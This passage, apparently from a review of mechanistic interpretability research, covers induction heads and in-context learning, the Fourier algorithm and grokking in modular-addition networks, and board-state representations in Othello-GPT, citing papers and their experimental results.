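Work on larger models has since confirmed that these heads are needed for copying random tokens and shown that copying ordinary text works differently. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find the heads that copy single tokens, they took each head's output from a prompt with a repeated random sequence, patched it into a prompt where nothing repeated, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.

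The researchers then ablated the highest-scoring heads and gave the models lists of ten items to copy or transform. Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, lost the ability to copy lists of random tokens. It could still copy English words, translate them, and give synonyms and antonyms. The failure isn't surprising, since the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on random tokens, but it is surprising that the model could still do the other tasks.

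A second set of heads, which Feucht and colleagues call *concept induction heads*, explains this. When a word consists of several tokens, these heads attend to its last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word, and carry that meaning forward. Ablating them damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of random tokens intact. When the researchers patched these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about something else, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child".

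With 32 of the token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b rewrote it as a list comprehension. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Removing the original mechanism stops a model from copying random tokens, but the model can still copy English through the second route, which carries meaning. Someone who knew only about the original mechanism might have predicted that removing it would stop all copying. Because random tokens have no meaning for the second route to carry, they are a good test of the first route but a poor guide to how a model copies prose.

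### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to use what appears earlier in its input. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

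The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) that induction heads produce in-context learning comes from ablations in small models. In those without MLP layers, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased the measured amount. The larger models were not ablated, and the evidence there was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. The paper acknowledges that both might have a common cause, such as the model first learning to combine heads across layers, which would allow many other mechanisms to form too.

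They also found heads in their largest model that met the strict definition and did more than copy. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make the broad claim plausible, but they give little evidence of how much of in-context learning such heads account for. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) calls the evidence for induction heads robust, but describes their appearance around the time of the change in loss as an "interesting coincidence".

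Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used "in-context learning" in its more common sense of learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, such as word pairs, and then a new case to answer.

They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs compactly represent the task. To find these, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The two groups barely overlapped, and in seven of the models no head was in the top 2% for both.

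But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while keeping the top-scoring heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

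Much of the conflict with the earlier work comes from the two definitions of in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt switched to the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. So induction heads seem to help models predict later tokens in a long text. For learning a task from examples, the broad claim looks wrong in all but small models. Anyone who used it to predict that a large model would stop learning from examples without its induction heads would have been wrong.

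Induction heads may still matter for how that ability develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, around when accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one, although some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

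## Modular addition: the Fourier algorithm and the pairs left out of training

Modular addition has few enough possible inputs to list them all, which nobody can do for a language model. To add modulo 113, you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, each with one right answer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and then worked out how it adds.

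The transformer has four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Every number is a separate token, and the input does not indicate that 50 comes after 49.

### Grokking

The network memorized its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, known as *grokking*, in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

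Grokking seems to depend on how training treats large weights. Nanda and colleagues used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight that isn't helping to lower the loss. Without it or some other form of regularization, their networks never generalized. With enough training pairs, the network learned both sets of pairs together, with no delay between them.

The pairs left out of training contain only numbers that the network saw in training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) makes the same point about a similar task, whose test set has only new combinations of known elements, so a network has to learn the rule for combining them. A network that had memorized (80, 50) could answer (50, 80) by ignoring the order, because a + b = b + a. But with 30% of the pairs in training, this shortcut would give the right answer for only about 30% of the remaining pairs, far below the network's actual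 accuracy.

### How the network adds

The network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix, which assigns each token its vector, represents the number a by

$$\cos(w_k a), \quad \sin(w_k a)$$

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency k is how many times the point goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 numbers. At k = 1, the circle is like a clock face with 113 hours. At k = 14, adding 1 moves the point by about 45 degrees. Adding 113 always brings it back to where it started, which is why angles suit modular addition. This network uses five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

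Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two angles. Call them A = w_k a and B = w_k b, so that A + B is the angle for the sum. School trigonometry gives its cosine and sine:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

The right-hand sides contain products of something that depends on a and something that depends on b. An attention head can produce these because its output is an attention weight times a vector. In this network, the equals sign divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is roughly

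$$0.5 + \gamma\left[\cos(w_k(a+\theta)) - \cos(w_k(b+\theta))\right]$$

for constants γ and θ. Multiplying this share by vectors that also contain sines and cosines gives the products. Two of the four heads do this, each mainly at one frequency. The other two just strengthen the waves already present in the input. Most of the MLP neurons also compute products at a single frequency.

The last step compares the sum with every candidate answer c. The output weights store cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), so one more identity gives cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The network adds these up over the key frequencies:

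$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The numbers α_k set how much each frequency counts. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

### Working through 50 + 80

The sum of 50 and 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. The table shows the five cosines for the right answer and three wrong ones, along with each answer's total when all frequencies are weighted equally.

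| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The row for 25 shows why the network needs several frequencies. At frequency 14 alone, 25 scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it above the right answer. Frequency 35 gives it −0.99, which brings its total well below the right answer's. The highest-scoring wrong answers overall are 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, at only 2.59. The neighboring answer 18 scores much lower, so being numerically close to the right answer doesn't help.

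The trained network doesn't weight its frequencies equally, so its logits differ from these sums. But if the weights are positive, the right answer always has the highest logit.

### Evidence from the weights, the activations and ablations

Some of the evidence comes from the weights alone. A Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much strength, and later parts of the network used just five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits could be reproduced from ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's overall size.

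To check whether the neurons compute angles of a + b, the researchers had to run the network. They measured the activations along the ten directions that the output matrix uses and compared them with cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)). Each cosine or sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along its direction.

Fitting the five numbers α_k to the logits gave a formula that explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. With only five adjustable numbers, the formula is unlikely to fit this well by chance. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the network's behavior that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise.

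Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73).

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed from run to run.

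### Telling a memorizing network from a generalizing one

A network that has memorized its training pairs and one that has learned to add both get those pairs right. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to build two *progress measures* that tell them apart during training:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It is low if the Fourier algorithm works well enough by itself.
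- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. It is high if the network relies on the Fourier algorithm, and stays low if the network has memorized the answers, because memorized answers spread over many frequencies.

In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary loss hardly changed on either set of pairs. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was replacing memorized answers with the Fourier algorithm. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after the circuit had formed, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, and accuracy on the left-out pairs jumped.

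The excluded loss could therefore have shown that the general method was taking over, thousands of epochs before the network's answers improved. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to watch because they had already analyzed the finished network. They mention that trying all 56 frequencies and taking the largest effect gave broadly similar results. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

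A general method can be present in the weights without controlling the output. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks, some of them trained on data with so many wrong labels that they never generalized. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights and used them to build idealized networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, while the networks they came from reached 0.40%. Anyone who checked only for the waves would have predicted correct addition from a network that nearly always got it wrong. Predicting its behavior correctly would also have required checking whether anything else in the network overrides the algorithm, which excluded and restricted loss are meant to test.

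### How much of this was prediction?

The Fourier formula very accurately describes the network's outputs on pairs left out of training. But Nanda and colleagues could run the network on the whole table of 12,769 pairs, so they had those outputs available when explaining the network. They fitted the α_k to all the logits, including those for left-out pairs, and calculating either progress measure takes a Fourier transform over the full table.

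The evidence from the weights doesn't have this problem. A researcher with only the weights could find the key frequencies, see that the output matrix responds to angles of a sum, and predict correct answers on pairs that nobody had tried. But there is still a gap at the middle step, where the neurons apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and colleagues established that this step produces the right waves, but they did so by examining activations on every input rather than deriving it from the weights.

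The correct answers were also a weak test, because any theory on which the network has learned to add predicts them. The formula's predictions about wrong answers are a much stronger test, because other theories can predict different scores for them. If the network had learned an ordinary number line, for example, you would expect 18 to be a close second to 17, and you wouldn't expect 33 to score higher than 18. The formula's good fit across all the logits, most of which belong to wrong answers, is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the network's accuracy.

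### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks that add perfectly use the same method as Nanda and colleagues' network. They called that method the *clock* because it adds angles as a clock does. They compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives a and b equal weight whatever their values, so the second network can't use attention to multiply.

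The second network, they concluded, uses a different method, which they called the *pizza*. It also places numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)\right)$$

Here E_a and E_b are the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center whose direction depends only on a + b. The possible answers therefore divide the disc into slices. The MLP layer then has to double the angle, which it can do with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two methods give different logits at each frequency:

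$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The clock formula gives the right answer a value of 1 for every pair. The pizza formula gives it a smaller value the further apart a and b are on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center. These pairs have different sums, but a network that uses the pizza formula with only this circle can't distinguish them.

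The pizza account predicts that a single circle will produce errors at particular values of a − b. These errors don't show in the complete network because it combines several circles, so Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in the embeddings and removed the rest. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at the predicted values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles, the constant-attention network recovered to 91.4% and the ordinary network reached 100%.

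They also isolated each of the constant-attention network's three main circles and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Both accounts fit the complete network's perfect answers, so only these finer measurements could distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that the logits depended on a − b when they proposed the pizza, so the errors are better evidence than the logit pattern. In the ordinary network, the logits varied with a + b when only one circle was left, which the clock account doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the final step becomes imprecise without the other circles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the angle-doubling step by running the MLP layer on every possible input, which doesn't show how the neurons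 do it.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the network's width and set the strength of attention at levels between the two extremes. Networks tended to learn clocks when attention was strong and pizzas when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Many networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had clearly circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The assumption that every network adding modulo 59 uses a clock would have been wrong for most of these transformers.

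### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi noted that two teams studying the task of combining these rearrangements reached contradictory explanations.

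Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the Fourier algorithm to every finite group. In their account, the network turns each element a into a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their product, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network then scores each candidate answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation matrix and the score is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

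The account predicts what the logits should look like before anyone looks inside the network. For rearrangements of five objects, scores from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits explained by these scores lowered the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that respond to simpler facts, such as whether the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to place 5. The 25 facts of this kind together identify any of the 120 rearrangements. A set of rearrangements that share one of these facts is called a *coset*. In 228 networks trained on five or six objects, the responses of over 99% of the neurons depended at least partly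 on coset membership.

Stander and colleagues also showed that a network counting shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' scores. Both accounts therefore predict the correlation that had looked like strong evidence for matrix multiplication. To distinguish between the accounts, Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value. A coset neuron signals membership by outputting zero, so making negative values positive shouldn't matter, and it might even help by keeping information that ReLU discards. Across 128 networks, accuracy was perfect after the change and the loss fell. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account doesn't predict this.

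That experiment was weaker evidence than it looked, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe and got results in the same direction. They argue that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. Their account combines the two descriptions, and they checked it by turning it into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Even so, they claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

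The combined account also explains why networks learn one kind of 4-by-4 matrix much more often than another that looks equally complex, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the kind learned more often and 100 for the other.

### A proposed common algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed that the various networks that learn modular addition all follow one general plan. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Only one number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, and that number is 10. The theorem guarantees exactly one solution because 91 = 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

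A prime such as 113 has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks do something similar, but only approximately. For 50 + 80, which is 17 modulo 113, frequency 14 would barely separate 17 from 25 or 33. It groups together answers that are a few steps of 8 apart, which they call an *approximate coset*. Each of the other frequencies groups the answers differently, and only the correct answer is in the favored group at every frequency.

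This account makes a prediction about networks nobody has trained yet. Let n be the modulus, and suppose a network adds up m cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Here ρ is a probability, not a matrix. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and making the modulus 100 times larger raises this only to nine. The number of frequencies should therefore grow with the logarithm of n. When the researchers trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, logarithmic curves closely fitted the frequency counts.

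Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception because they learn every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The same group disputes the difference between clocks and pizzas in a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, grouped by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. Averaging pairs of points on a circle produces a disc, so even the supposed clock looked like a pizza at this stage. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

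If they are right, Zhong and colleagues described the first half of the ordinary network's computation incorrectly. The two networks would still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a − b, and someone predicting the networks' errors would need to know that difference.

It also remains unclear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that showing a network *can* add with Fourier features doesn't explain why training should find them. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one prevails depends on how strong each is at the start and how well its phases line up. The frequencies found in one network therefore can't be used to predict those in another, so a researcher who wants to predict the second network's logits has to read its weights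 too.

### Multiplication and pictures

Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed for a while to use a messier method. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the networks' embeddings and found every frequency at about the same strength. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that they got this result because they had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and its exponent is called its *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. A network that already had a way to add could therefore multiply by adding the exponents. When Nguyen reordered the embeddings by exponent, what had looked disordered showed four strong frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single one. About 80% of training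 runs gave this result.

This suggests that the Fourier account can guide research on a task it wasn't developed for. The discrete logarithm gives the order in which to look for waves, and there might have been none. But Nguyen's evidence is mainly the waves, and waves in the weights don't always control the output. The network's 100% accuracy on the 70% of pairs left out of training makes that less of a worry here.

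The same identities appear in a network that draws its answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used 23 handwritten letters to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. They trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to take pictures of two letters and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. They held out 10% of the pairs from training and kept (a, b) and (b, a) together, so the model could not answer a held-out pair by recalling the same two letters in the opposite order.

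With one picture per letter, the model used four frequencies, and the trigonometric identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the activations that encode the sum. With 256 pictures per letter, it needed an extra layer, placed before attention, to sort the varied handwriting into letters. With that layer, it drew the right letter for 94% of the held-out pairs.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the waves in the model's activations could show when it stops calculating. Partway through the drawing process, they replaced the unfinished answer with a noisy picture of the wrong letter. Early on, the model could still correct it, but from step 20 of 50 onward it always cleaned up the wrong letter instead. Correction failed at about the point where the waves broke up fastest. Across different moduli and two sets of handwriting, the timing of this breakup explained 84% of the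 variance in when correction failed. The waves could therefore give a fairly good estimate of when a wrong letter becomes permanent, although they report a correlation rather than a forecast.

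## Othello models: a board state inside a network that only saw moves

Researchers could run the modular-addition networks on every possible input. The board game Othello has far too many possible games for that, but a short program can list the legal moves in any position, so researchers can still check a network's answers on positions it has never seen.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two discs of each color in the center. Black goes first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of that player's color. All trapped discs then change color. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

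Because of these flips, a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square. A disc can change color many times, so a person would have to replay the game to find its current color.

### Training on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move of a game from the moves before it. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square outside the center four. They didn't give the network a board or tell it that B4 and C4 are neighbors or that moves flip discs.

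One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games from human championships. On games left out of training, the random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

To check for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves, and trained another network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. It can't have memorized the missing games, although it may have seen some of the same boards, because different move orders can lead to the same board. But this result doesn't rule out the main rival account, that the network relied on statistics about which moves tend to follow which others, without keeping track of the board.

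### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the activations. The nonlinear probe is a small network with a hidden layer, so it might compute part of the board itself from a record of the moves. But it did badly on the untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves. Most of the computation of the board state therefore seems to happen inside the trained network.

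Since a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the board, the researchers then changed the board inside it.

### Changing one disc

They chose a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different color there. Each adjustment was

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where x is the residual stream at the latest move, p(x) is the board that the probe reads from it, and B′ is the board the researchers want it to read. L measures the difference between the two boards, and α is the step size. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on B′.

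For example, suppose black opens with C5, which flips D5 from white to black. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If we edit D5 back to white, C6 becomes illegal because it depended on trapping the black disc there. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would trap a black disc against the white one at D5. A network that uses the edited board should favor B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach this position, since black's C5 always flips D5, so the network can't have learned the answer from games that passed through it.

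Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards real games can reach and 1,000 that led to boards they can't. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. After editing, the top N moves must therefore have been exactly the legal ones on at least about 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

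This prediction is precise because it is a specific set of squares out of 60, fixed in advance by the rules of Othello. However, the researchers chose which layers to edit by seeing what worked best. The rival account gives no reason to expect the right moves on unreachable boards, because no game in the training data leads to them.

The best results required editing five layers in turn. In one case that Li and colleagues show, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original color, presumably because it still had access to unedited information from earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also helped, but less. The paper compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers read and write the board, so controlling the network may require changing several layers.

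Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural states applies here, because an edit could activate a pathway that plays no part in ordinary games. But that pathway would have to predict the right squares on nearly all of 2,000 different boards, which seems hard to do without something close to the rules of Othello.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to report the wrong labels, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the random-game network to report whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black-or-white linear probes.

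Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the "black"/"white" labels and the "mine"/"theirs" labels, since a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's. If the network stores ownership relative to the player to move, the direction that represents "black" reverses after every move, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't identify a disc's color on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend to every other move in the list, and therefore only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

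These probes would also partly work on a network that only remembered who had played on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared probes with summaries of the game that record who played where and how long ago but leave out disc flips. It concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the relative labels.

The linear account made editing much simpler. If a direction v in the residual stream means "this square is mine", adding it should be enough to change the disc's owner:

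$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

It also suggested edits that nobody had tried on this network. Adding the "empty" direction should erase a disc, which never happens in a real game. The network also turned out to have a direction for discs that the latest move has flipped, and subtracting it should undo the flip. Nanda and colleagues tested these edits with the same scoring:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
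|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Vector addition worked slightly better than the nonlinear method for changing a disc's owner (0.10 errors against 0.12) and much better for erasing discs (0.02 against 0.11). Baldwin (2024) retrained the linear probes and also reports nearly perfect edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Undoing a flip worked less well, so the direction used for this edit seems to be only part of how the network represents ownership.

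Part of the mechanism for tracking empty squares is visible in the weights. Each token represents the square where a player has just placed a disc, and heads in the first layer copy this information to later positions. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate the vector these heads write for each move, and found that it points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction (the average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite). After the first layer's attention heads, the probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

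### New games and edited boards test different predictions

If the network computes a board and uses it to find legal moves, two predictions follow. Given a new game as input, the network should compute the correct board and output legal moves. If researchers edit its internal board state, it should output the moves that are legal on the edited board.

The first prediction has held up well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the released random-game network predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. But this result does little to support the board account, because rival accounts also predict it.

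The edits distinguish the accounts much better but, like other interventions, they test only the second step, which here runs from board to moves.

Passes may offer a way to predict where the network will make errors. The move list doesn't mark them, so a pass leaves two moves by the same player in a row. Heads that separate the players by alternating positions would then assign the earlier moves to the wrong players, which should cause more errors. The error rate after a pass was 1.33%, about 23 times the overall rate, but a shortage of passes in the training games could have the same effect. The network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, so it must have some way to handle passes that simple alternation doesn't explain.

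The board account is also incomplete late in the game. If the network computes legal moves from the board, the right board should appear in an earlier layer than the right moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, the right moves sometimes appeared first, and that this became more common toward the end. The probes also became less accurate. Edits still worked, so the network still uses the board, but it probably also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Predicting an illegal move from a wrong board in the activations might therefore often fail.

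### Many local rules instead of one procedure

Work from 2024 suggested that Othello-GPT updates the board by combining many separate rules, each tied to particular squares, whereas a person could use the same procedure for every move, checking all eight directions from the new disc. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work, a neuron in an early layer that implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

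This rule is often right, because a move at A4 is likely to have trapped discs along that line. But the move may have been legal because it trapped discs in another direction, in which case B4 could still be "mine". Other neurons then have to correct the mistake. Researchers have proposed that language models do arithmetic by combining many rules in a similar way.

A network can use local rules and still have an internal board, since the rules describe how it computes the board and finds moves from it. But local rules change what we should expect on untested positions. A network that applied one procedure everywhere would handle a familiar pattern equally well in any part of the board. With separate rules, success on one line of squares is weak evidence of success on another, and errors should be more common where few rules apply or where several are wrong at once. Predicting a particular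 error would require knowing most of the rules that apply to that position.

Singh and colleagues tried to find the rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as "is D1 theirs?" The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing the well-described neurons with their trees' outputs kept the network's accuracy high, but removing those neurons reduced it sharply.

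They then tested whether the rules predict the effects of ablation (removing neurons). Different lines of discs can make the same move legal. If certain neurons detect a particular line, removing them should make the network less likely to choose the move when that line makes it legal, but not when a different line does. For 48 squares away from the center, ablation reduced the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the target line and 8% of those with the comparison line.

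The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but the effect was often weak. In about two-thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Their method also leaves out circuits that handle flips more generally. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes flips with rules of the same form, each specifying a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. The network may therefore be more systematic than a list of unrelated rules.

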